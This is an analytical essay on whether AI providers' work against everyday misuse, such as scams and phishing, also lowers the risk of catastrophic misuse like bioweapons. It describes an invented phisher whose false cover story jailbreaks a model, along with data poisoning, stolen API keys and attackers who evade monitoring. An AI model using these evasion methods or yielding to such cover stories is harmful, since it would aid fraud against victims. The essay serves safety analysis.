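# Whether defending against minor AI misuse makes catastrophic misuse less likely

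## The claim, and how misuse of AI systems is caught and stopped

Misuse of an AI system is harmful use that its developer did not intend. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) distinguishes it from "harm by design", where the developer also intends the harm, as with an app made to produce fake nude images of real people. Fraudsters, hackers and propagandists misuse AI systems every day, mostly in small ways, and the companies that run those systems employ teams to catch them.

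The claim is that this routine work against small misuse also makes a catastrophe less likely. If it is right, each scam or data theft that a company catches leaves defenders better prepared for someone who wants AI help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid.

On the learning view, the claim is true because responding to frequent minor misuse produces defences that also make catastrophic misuse less likely. On the mismatch view, those defences fail against the rare, skilled attackers who could cause a catastrophe. On the anticipation view, companies and governments should use threat models and simulated attacks to build defences against the worst cases before incidents occur. The mismatch and anticipation views are compatible, and someone can accept the learning view for hacking but reject it for biology.

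### Minor and catastrophic misuse

Minor misuse means deliberate harmful use of an AI system that does limited, recoverable damage, such as a scam, a phishing campaign (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) or a single data theft. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes two typical cases from a report by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One group used the chatbot to write promotional text for a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia, then led victims through increasingly expensive "missions". Another group posed as law firms and as the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, and demanded upfront fees, supposedly to recover lost money.

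Catastrophic misuse means deliberate use of an AI system that contributes to mass deaths or comparable damage. Any exact threshold is a convention, but *California SB 53* (2025) sets a legal threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures, and its amended text takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

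The size of the harm in that definition is useful here, but the other conditions fit misuse less well. Both laws count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so a person who steers a model step by step through an attack on a water system seems to fall outside that clause. Both also count a model that escapes its developer's control, which can happen without anyone misusing it.

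The distinction between minor and catastrophic misuse depends on the damage done, regardless of the attacker's skill. Some cases therefore fall awkwardly between the two, such as the suspected Russian espionage against Ukrainian government and military targets that Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports. The spies were skilled, but as far as outsiders can tell, the damage was well below the statutory threshold.

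Nobody knows well how much minor misuse there is. The largest figure comes from account bans. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that it banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million between July and December 2025, and 11.4 million between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

The total behind this sixteenfold rise includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, and the company gives no breakdown by reason, so the rise cannot be read as sixteen times as much crime. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), an article in a Russian business daily, uses the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing to estimate that customers whom the company later judged to be rule-breakers paid it between $1.66 billion and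 $2.33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 5 to 7% of its revenue. The violations include unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries such as Russia, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, so many of the banned users may only have wanted access to a chatbot.

Another difficulty with the count is that broader enforcement seems to produce more mistaken bans. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and reversed about 1,500 bans, or 4% (Anthropic, 2025). In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or nearly 11%.

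The number based on victims' complaints is much smaller. The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on 2025, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts them at over 22,000, with losses of $893 million. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about a million complaints in total and nearly $21 billion in losses, so roughly 2% of complaints and 4% of losses were AI-related. The FBI warns that these figures may be too low, which is plausible because the victim of a well-written phishing email usually cannot tell whether AI wrote it.

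The smallest collection is the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit builds from press reports. Hoffmann counts more than 1,200 entries since November 2020, including accidents, and notes that relying on journalism skews the collection towards attention-grabbing incidents. Even on the low counts, defenders see thousands of minor cases a year. They have nothing like as many cases of catastrophic misuse to learn from, which is why the dispute exists.

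### A phishing case from the first prompt to the shared warning

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes six steps the company takes to handle misuse: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. An invented case illustrates them. A man opens an account with an AI provider, pays with a stolen card, and sets out to collect passwords from a regional bank's customers.

The man meets some safeguards before anyone has noticed him. Safeguards are everything a provider does to stop misuse, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes them as layers: a usage policy that says what users may not do, training that shapes how the model responds, tests for harmful outputs, real-time enforcement, and a search for new forms of misuse. When the man asks for an email that will trick bank customers, the model refuses because its developer trained it to. He tries again, this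 time saying that he works in the bank's security department and wants to test the staff.

This second request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve good or bad ends and its wording alone does not show which the user intends. Companies do send fake phishing emails to their own employees, so the model writes the email. The man's cover story has worked as a simple jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse.

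Next, the provider may detect the misuse. The man asks for two hundred variants of the email and a copy of the bank's login page. A classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or flags those it rates as harmful, flags the login page. Monitoring across the whole account shows that he wants the page to forward passwords to a private server, which nobody testing staff would need. The provider might also learn of him from outside sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources alongside the company's own tools and enforcement staff. Anthropic also pays vendors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

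A person on a threat intelligence team then investigates, starting by reading what the user did. These teams trace misuse to the people behind it, ban their accounts and pass on what they learn. In this case, the investigator finds a list of three thousand addresses and a running tally of stolen passwords, which the man had asked the model to keep tidy. Real scammers have used models for similar administrative work. Help Net Security reports that the operators of the Indonesian dating scam used OpenAI's models to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers and to write status reports that gave each target a projected payout. An AI provider may therefore see how a scam is run as well as the messages it sends, which are all that an email provider sees. However, OpenAI could not verify the revenue that these scammers claimed.

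To attribute the activity, the investigators look for links to other accounts. They find the same stolen card and network address on eleven more. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that Anthropic traced more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies that were copying Claude's abilities. It relied on network addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Attribution often doesn't produce a name. OpenAI tied two propaganda campaigns to Russia and Iran in October 2026 without identifying the ultimate operators, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. In the invented case, the provider learns that one person runs all twelve accounts but not who he is.

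The provider now bans all twelve. Tech Policy Press (2024) lists bans among several tools. A provider can also limit how often a user may query the model, switch off particular features, forbid particular uses or, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Bans take the least effort and are the easiest to get round. Vedomosti describes a market of middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked Claude accounts, and the phisher could buy another account from one of them. Identity checks make it harder to come back. Anthropic has begun to ask for them in "a few use cases", according to the copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026).

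So far the provider has dealt with only one man. The learning view depends on the step after the ban, in which the provider uses what it found to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. It might train its classifier on the two hundred emails, or add a rule that a user who claims to work for a bank must give evidence before the model will copy the bank's login page. Anthropic says that these changes help prevent "similar misuse". The three views disagree in large part about how broad "similar" is.

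Finally, the provider shares what it found with governments, partner companies and the public. The easiest finding to share is an indicator, which is a trace of an attacker such as a web domain, network address, file fingerprint or pattern of behaviour. The bank can block the domain that collects the passwords, and an email service can filter messages that link to it. AI Central's *The Criminalization of AI* reprints Anthropic's account of a 2025 case that went through the whole sequence. A criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity, introduced a new detection method and gave technical indicators to the authorities.

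Some safeguards did not come from this cycle, including two that a phishing case would probably not have suggested. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the first, which began with red teaming, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, probed Claude for a year. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine, and the company built defences from it. The second is trusted access, in which a provider gives the riskiest capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic, for example, manually vets the organisations that may use its models without certain classifiers.

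### Models that anyone can download

Almost everything that happened to the phisher depended on his requests running on the provider's computers. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy the model and run it in private.

In that setting, the developer has no account to ban and cannot recall the copies. The requests never reach the developer, so it cannot screen them with classifiers, monitor them or investigate them. Tech Policy Press describes the ability to use the tools above on such models as minimal or non-existent. Copies of the model keep their refusal training, but a user who holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

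Attackers already combine ChatGPT with other companies' models. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, by a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but the user later returned for help polishing status reports on it. The wider operation also used local models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could ban the account and learn from the reports, but it had no comparable control over the work done on the other models.

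The new California and New York laws leave part of this gap open because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future. When someone misuses a downloadable model, the people who can still learn about it are mostly outside the developer, such as the bank that receives the phishing emails or the police who seize a laptop. This matters less if downloadable models lag far behind the best hosted ones in the skills needed to cause a catastrophe.

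### Five links

For the routine work on minor misuse to make a catastrophe less likely, five things have to be true.

1. Somebody notices the misuse. A phisher who spreads dull requests over many accounts, or who runs a downloaded model at home, teaches the provider nothing.
2. The misuse leads to a change. A ban by itself removes one customer and leaves the system as it was.
3. The change works on attacks of another kind. The share of an improvement that carries over from minor to catastrophic misuse is its transfer, and it can differ widely within a single case. A classifier that recognises fake bank pages is no help with questions about growing a virus, while a tool that links twelve accounts to one person might be.
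4. The improvement outpaces what attackers learn. Each refusal also tells the phisher which cover story failed.
5. The lesson reaches every provider and authority that an attacker could meet, since the attacker needs only one that has not heard. The law does little here so far. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" and New York 72 hours, but neither definition covers an ordinary scam, so these statutes leave the sharing of lessons from minor misuse to the companies' discretion.

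The claim depends on all five links holding. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice a link can hold partially, and a classifier that stops some dangerous users is worth having even if it misses others, so the calculation is only a reason not to judge the claim by its strongest link. Later sections present the strongest case for each of the three views, then test the links against the evidence.

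## The case that small incidents build the defences needed against large ones

The learning view draws on a theory of risk that Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, set out in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The book contrasts two ways of dealing with danger, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it before it does damage. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them how to recover in better shape. In Wildavsky's example from medicine, a government that forbids the sale of certain drugs is anticipating harm, whereas an industry that invents new drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

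Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because anticipation depends on foresight that planners seldom have. Resilience comes from trial and error, in which many separate people, firms and institutions try things, fail in small ways and adapt. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, summarises his argument sympathetically in *Risks in the Modern World*. It contrasts trial and error with "trial without error", roughly the demand that nobody try anything until somebody has shown it to be safe.

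The argument draws support from ecology. According to the essay *Carrying the Fire*, the ecologist C. S. Holling found that ecosystems exposed to constant disturbance and wide swings in climate became highly resilient, while populations in mild, stable conditions coped worse with climatic extremes. Holling's small and large shocks were both weather, so his finding gives reason to expect that a population used to frost will survive a hard winter, but not that it will survive a new disease. By analogy, an AI provider that fights off scammers every day may be better prepared for larger attacks of the same kind, but not necessarily for a different kind of misuse.

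Trial and error also requires errors that leave someone able to learn from them. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm outright. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already argued in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, society needs to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover" instead of only reacting to those it can overcome. Catastrophic misuse of AI looks like such a difficulty. To apply Wildavsky's theory to it, a defender of the learning view must also claim that recoverable harms teach society how to prevent unrecoverable ones.

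Sim Sitkin's *Learning Through Failure* (1992) made a similar argument about organisations, calling it "the strategy of small losses". The argument applies only to some failures. According to Psych Safety, a guide to workplace research, Sitkin counts a failure as "intelligent" if it results from carefully planned action, has an uncertain outcome, is modest in scale, meets with a quick response, and happens in a domain familiar enough for people to learn from it. Abuse that a provider catches while closely monitoring a new model's release to a few hundred customers would meet most of these criteria, but a large scam discovered a year late would not. The criteria concern learning in the domain where the failure happened, so they don't establish whether lessons from fraud help prevent other kinds of misuse.

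### Learning from models already in use

OpenAI bases its release policy on a similar idea, which it calls iterative deployment. The company releases gradually more capable models, studies how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next release. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers roughly the first two years, starting in June 2020, when the company began giving outside developers access to its models.

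OpenAI often found different kinds of misuse from those it had feared most. Its staff had studied AI-written propaganda for years, and they designed their first rules and detection systems around expected risks such as misleading political content and malware. They then caught and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse the language model GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. They had not anticipated some of these purposes, and others were more common than they had expected. The company's examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies.

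OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because people in earlier propaganda campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading content look more popular than it is, could be the greater risk. Its staff also found that academic test sets often failed to reflect the misuse they were seeing, and built their own classifiers for hate speech, violence, self-harm and similar content. They used these classifiers to filter the training data as well, which is one way to apply lessons from one model to the next.

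This is good evidence that even well-informed people predict misuse badly, and OpenAI's account deserves some trust because it is reporting its own mistakes. It is weaker evidence that dealing with minor misuse prepares anyone for a catastrophe. OpenAI could count only the actors it caught, so any skilled propagandists who went unnoticed would have made the feared misuse look rarer than it was. It also gives no breakdown by type. The improvements it describes are against spam, abuse and other minor misuse, and it adds in a footnote that it does not claim the same approach suits every AI system.

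OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated statement of principles, gives the more general argument, based on how AI progresses. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. Developers would then make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing a model would help safety. If AI instead jumped suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ability, developers would learn little about tomorrow's systems from today's, and it would make sense to treat each system with more caution than it seems to need. OpenAI earlier took that approach with GPT-2, a language model that it at first withheld.

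This argument has a gap. Iterative deployment provides lessons from incidents only if harm, as well as ability, grows in small steps, and smooth progress in what models can do does not guarantee smooth growth in the harm people do with them. Fraud probably does grow smoothly, since a slightly better model produces slightly more convincing scams and slightly more victims. But a model might get a little better each year at guiding laboratory work and contribute to no harm until the year someone succeeds in making a working pathogen.

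### Defences outside the model

Other writers expect most of the useful learning to happen outside AI companies. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They think society will need more adaptation as powerful models get cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build such a model, it gets harder to rely on all of them to add safeguards.

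Their running example is spear phishing, which means phishing with messages tailored to particular people. A criminal uses a model to automate such messages and gets into an arms manufacturer's systems. He sells what he finds to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or works out its weaknesses, and people die as a result. Bernardi and colleagues identify three points at which society can still intervene after the criminal has the model:

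- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. Companies can hide their employees' names and contact details, and governments can make punishment more likely.
- Defence stops the attempt from succeeding. Companies can train staff to recognise phishing, install tools that warn of suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a theft. The manufacturer can keep false documents among the real ones, and governments can give staff who have unwritten know-how fewer reasons to work for the foreign state.

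To keep choosing and improving such measures, society has to go through a cycle of identifying and forecasting a risk, finding and comparing possible responses, putting the best of them into practice, and measuring how well they work. The authors call a society resilient if it is good at this. They do not apply the cycle to the phishing example, but suppose that employees at the arms manufacturer report a run of well-written emails that imitate suppliers. The security team works out what the sender is after, compares training with stricter approval rules, and chooses training. It sends harmless test emails before and after the training to see whether fewer people hand over their passwords. If many still do, the team starts the cycle again and perhaps adopts the approval rules too.

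The example offers one of the better arguments for the learning view, although the paper does not use it that way. The first email can be much the same whether the thief wants payroll data or a weapon design, so employees who have learned from ordinary scams to report odd messages have also learned to report the first step in a far more serious attack. Lessons from small incidents should carry over well wherever a catastrophic attack includes a step that petty criminals take every day.

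The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute, that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, because the model usually lacks the context to recognise misuse. In a phishing attack, for example, the attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, writes personal messages and uses the passwords he collects. None of these tasks is malicious by itself, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's own software. Refusals may slow down casual attackers, but email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training provide most of the protection.

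They may underrate what a provider can see, since monitoring a whole account can reveal the plan, as it did with the invented bank phisher. But if an attacker splits the work between providers, or does part of it on a downloaded model, no single company sees enough to recognise the plan. Downstream defences still work in that case. An email filter, for example, blocks a message regardless of which model wrote it, which partly closes the gap that downloadable models leave in providers' safeguards.

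Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. They argue that whatever protects society from existing bioterrorism, such as restricted access to dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against bioterrorists who use AI. This claim is about defences within one field, so it does not imply that stopping AI-aided scams makes a biological attack harder.

### When many small attackers come first

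Internet worms are at least one historical case that resembles what the learning view predicts. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the internet made possible these programs, which copy themselves from one computer to the next. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Software makers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically, issuing fixes faster and paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. When a company fixes a flaw because a teenager exploited it, the fix also stops a hostile state from using that flaw.

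The paper concedes that the transition was not smooth or painless, and that government action might have prevented some of the harm. It expects similar trouble from AI-aided hacking, especially for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. So the history shows that defenders can catch up after a wave of damaging but recoverable attacks, but it is weaker evidence about a field in which the first successful attack is already a disaster.

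The blog post *Always Account for Adaptation* comes closest to stating the learning view. It considers data poisoning, in which someone plants texts online so that models trained on them pick up a bias or a hidden flaw. The post argues that if this were easy, many others besides hostile states would do it. Companies would use it to promote their products, campaigners their politics, and programmers their software. AI developers would have to work hard to prevent poisoning, or customers would stop trusting their models. Either way, the world would already have adjusted by the time a hostile state tried it.

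The post applies similar reasoning to computer security. It suggests that most people and organisations have poor security because attacks rarely hurt them enough to justify anything better, so they could make plenty of cheap improvements if attacks became more common. That is plausible for a household that has not turned on two-step login, but less clearly true of a hospital with old equipment and no money to replace it.

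Both arguments depend on many small attackers using the same methods as the dangerous attacker. Hacking already has them, and data poisoning might attract them. But no large population of petty criminals makes mildly harmful pathogens, so minor attacks do not force everyone else to prepare for biological weapons.

### How long society has to adapt

A society that learns from attacks also needs time to act on those lessons. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner considers how much time it will have. She criticises a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards to models. She agrees that even a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but she thinks that trying to block access indefinitely would fail, and would become more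 intrusive as it failed.

Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls quickly. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but matching what last year's best model could do gets cheaper. If a model became able to help a novice attack the power grid, only a few companies would at first have the computing power to run it. But Toner says it is often "only a couple of years" before something that needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a good gaming chip. Restricting access to that ability would then mean monitoring a huge number of ordinary computers.

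She calls this interval an adaptation buffer, during which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers can use those abilities. Short delays in releasing models openly would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do.

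Narayanan and Kapoor estimate a much shorter gap, a few months at most, between the most advanced models and publicly available ones. Toner's couple of years is the time until a model with the ability can run on a home computer, while their few months is the time until people can download a comparable model or pay to use one. An attacker who can rent computing power does not have to wait for a model that fits on his laptop, so the shorter estimate applies to him. A few months is not long for a hospital or a water company to replace its systems.

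### Better data, practised institutions and money

Small incidents could improve defences by giving providers better data for their safeguards, giving institutions practice, and making the public and politicians more willing to pay for defence. Writers on the learning view tend to treat these effects as one, but the effects differ in how closely a small attack must resemble a large one to help defend against it.

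Of the benefits that small incidents may bring, better data depends most on how closely they resemble large ones. OpenAI's classifiers for hate speech were useful because users kept producing hate speech. The resemblance may be in behaviour rather than subject matter. A tool for linking accounts could catch a would-be bioterrorist, but only if he buys and uses accounts the way scammers do.

Practice on small incidents helps against a large attack only if the same people and channels handle both, though the attack's methods can be new. Each case that goes from detection to a shared warning teaches investigators whom to call and forces lawyers to decide what a company may disclose. Bernardi and colleagues recommend information-sharing networks as a defence against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a network that companies use every week for fraud would probably work better in an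 emergency than one they had never tried. But a company with a good contact in a police fraud unit may still not know anyone at a public health laboratory.

Small incidents need not technically resemble large ones to make people willing to pay for defences. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of road safety. Complaints about unsafe cars peaked in 1965, and deaths began to fall from about 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. The essay credits seatbelts, airbags, speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Repeated, visible harm helped create the demand for protection, but that demand was for protection from car crashes. If AI-enabled fraud angers voters, they are likely to get protection from fraud, and someone will have to persuade them that the same budget should also cover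 vaccines.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments have long spent too little on defending against dangers such as pandemics, and they would welcome it if fear of AI gave that work "added urgency". Their 2026 essay gives little sign that this has happened. Resilience requires many agencies, legislatures and private bodies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting AI companies looks easier because the president can do it alone. Regulators did, however, introduce new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. But they had only one industry to regulate, and everybody in it had seen the crash.

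All three mechanisms can operate together for hacking, because petty and catastrophic attackers use many of the same techniques and some of the same investigators pursue both. For biological weapons the data mechanism contributes little, so the learning view depends on practised institutions and on funding driven by public fear.

### Conditions that its defenders attach

The most common condition attached to this argument is that society must adapt quickly enough. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood, and they warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. They are especially concerned about harm that becomes permanent unless it is stopped early, because even a temporary failure to adapt would then last too long. Toner adds that a new technique might suddenly make models that people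 have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to adapt. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she would not "particularly like our chances".

*Always Account for Adaptation* argues that adaptation could fail if AI abilities are secret, belong to very few people, or develop suddenly. It describes these conditions as hard to sustain but likely to occur together. The post discusses hidden AI systems, but skilled attackers also hide their plans, and defenders cannot adapt to an attack they do not know about.

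OpenAI qualifies its policy by describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. It also says that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way, in which case it might restrict them to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself. Restricting release seems prudent, but it weakens the argument from deployment for the models most able to help with a catastrophe, because they would have the least public use to learn from.

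Several of these writers defend adaptation without claiming that minor misuse prepares society for catastrophic misuse. Bernardi and colleagues treat incidents as one of four sources of information about a risk. The others are what people can learn before a system is developed, before it is released, and from its ordinary use. They cite two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. Narayanan and Kapoor want trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that defenders find the gaps before a terrorist does. Toner's warnings come from tests of the newest models, and her suggestions for biology include broad-spectrum vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. A government could start on all of these before any incident occurred.

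## The case that small incidents train the wrong defences

Internet security improved partly because teenagers and hostile states exploited the same flaws. On the mismatch view, minor and catastrophic misuse of AI overlap too little for this to happen again, so getting better at stopping scammers does little to help a provider prevent a catastrophe. Nobody seems to have published this case as a whole. Parts of it appear in essays on biological weapons, an analysis of threat intelligence and the AI companies' own reports, some of them written by people who would reject the conclusion. Together, the parts make five arguments, and any of them could be wrong without undermining the others.

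### Scammers and mass murderers are different people

Killing a great many people takes both motive and ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate and a promising career to lose, so very few such people want to. The exceptions are hard to catch. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, was himself a biodefence researcher.

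The argument also needs a second premise, that defences fitted to ordinary offenders miss people like these. Sørensen (2026) makes a similar argument in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*. She argues that AI companies build safeguards against novices because the risk from novices is easy to measure, by giving a model to someone with no background and seeing whether he gets further than he would with a search engine. She is responding to a Danish government assessment of biological threats, which by her account finds that AI gives limited help to people without professional training and significant help to competent ones. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Sørensen is criticising how companies test for bioterrorism risk, not what they learn from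 fraud, but a romance scammer has even less in common with a trained virologist than her novice does.

AI might make the first premise false. Amodei mainly fears that a model will give a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a virologist, and in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) he says that unskilled attackers might have had the most to gain. If he is right, the catastrophic attacker could be as careless as a scammer. Such an attacker might use his own account and say what he wants, and the safeguards that providers developed against careless people would work well against him.

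The evidence on whether novices get that much help is mixed. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, concludes that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. But Transformer reports a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks, with help from either a language model or the ordinary internet. Only 5 to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

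In hacking, the two populations have already begun to merge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone activist, various criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns against many victims that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, and the company's risk ratings for 832 banned accounts rose during the year they covered.

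Even when the people differ, they may reach the model by the same route. Anthropic describes a black market in stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. Resellers rotate through these keys and open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. A network of fake dating apps got access through resellers, as did some of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases. A French-speaking activist attacked political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Shutting down a reseller or spotting a stolen key therefore works against all these users, whatever they ask the model to do.

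The attackers who worry Amodei most, though, may not need a reseller. Many customers use resellers because Anthropic does not serve their country. A scientist at an American institute can open an account directly, and someone with Ivins's job would probably have passed an identity check and might have qualified for trusted access.

Some large attacks also grow out of small ones. One Russian-speaking criminal first broke into hotel booking and financial platforms, then used the same methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. Stopping such people while they are still stealing customer records may prevent something worse. But none of these intrusions came close to a catastrophe,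 and dating scammers have no comparable path to virology.

Investigators could settle part of this question by recording, for each of their most serious cases, how the user got and paid for access and whether that method was already familiar from fraud cases. If it usually was, defences against resellers and stolen cards would deserve credit for helping against serious misuse as well as fraud. Investigators would learn little about insiders with legitimate accounts, who may be too few to appear in these cases.

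### Bans leave the careful attackers behind

Suppose 1,000 people are misusing a model, 990 of them careless and ten skilled, and each round of enforcement catches 90% of the careless users and 10% of the skilled ones. After one round, 99 careless and nine skilled users remain. After two rounds, about ten careless and eight skilled users remain, so the skilled share has risen from 1% to 45%.

In this invented example, bans raise the skilled share of attackers, but that doesn't mean bans do harm. The number of skilled attackers falls, and investigators have far fewer careless ones to distract them. Real providers also gain new careless users every day, so the skilled share would never get so high. Bans would backfire only if the remaining attackers became harder to detect than before, either because they learned from being caught or because they moved somewhere the provider cannot monitor.

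Some attackers learn from detection. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until none recognised it.

The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* focuses more on attackers who stop using hosted models. It describes providers' logs as the clearest source on how attackers use AI, because they record exactly what each user asked. It expects attackers to abandon hosted models if downloadable ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become strict enough to prevent attacks, or if most attacks don't need the best models.

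Other sources are poor substitutes for those logs. Skilled attackers rarely share their methods on underground forums, and investigators who examine a hacked computer often cannot tell whether AI was involved. The essay therefore predicts that defenders will collect more data on AI-aided attacks in general while the most advanced attacks become harder to detect. A provider's additional data would then come mostly from less dangerous attackers.

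But an attacker who leaves for a downloadable model gets worse help if the best one is months behind the best hosted model. For a task at the edge of what AI can do, that may decide whether he succeeds. An attacker who stays may also have to use a weaker model, like the bird flu researcher whom Anthropic's classifiers confined to its weakest models. This is a good reply for tasks that only the newest models can do, but a poor one for phishing, which older models do well enough.

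A provider cannot count the attackers it misses, so a test of this argument would have to start from attacks that others discovered. Google's threat intelligence group already compares logs from its Gemini models with forensic evidence from real attacks. If several providers did this every year for attacks found by others, they could estimate what share of skilled attackers their monitoring had missed. If the argument is right, that share will rise as bans become more common.

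### The most dangerous requests look like ordinary work

Sørensen describes a hypothetical scientist who asks a model a hundred questions about protein structure, sample purification and stability. People doing legitimate work ask the same questions thousands of times a day. Someone developing a weapon would ask them too, and because he would already have chosen his goal, he would have no reason to mention it. If classifiers and refusal training rely on dangerous topics and stated intentions, more examples of openly malicious users will only improve detection of users like them.

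Anthropic accepts much of this. It regards open malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, and doubts that a classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work. Sometimes the user may not know what the work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even a careful reading of their questions would not have revealed an intent to build weapons.

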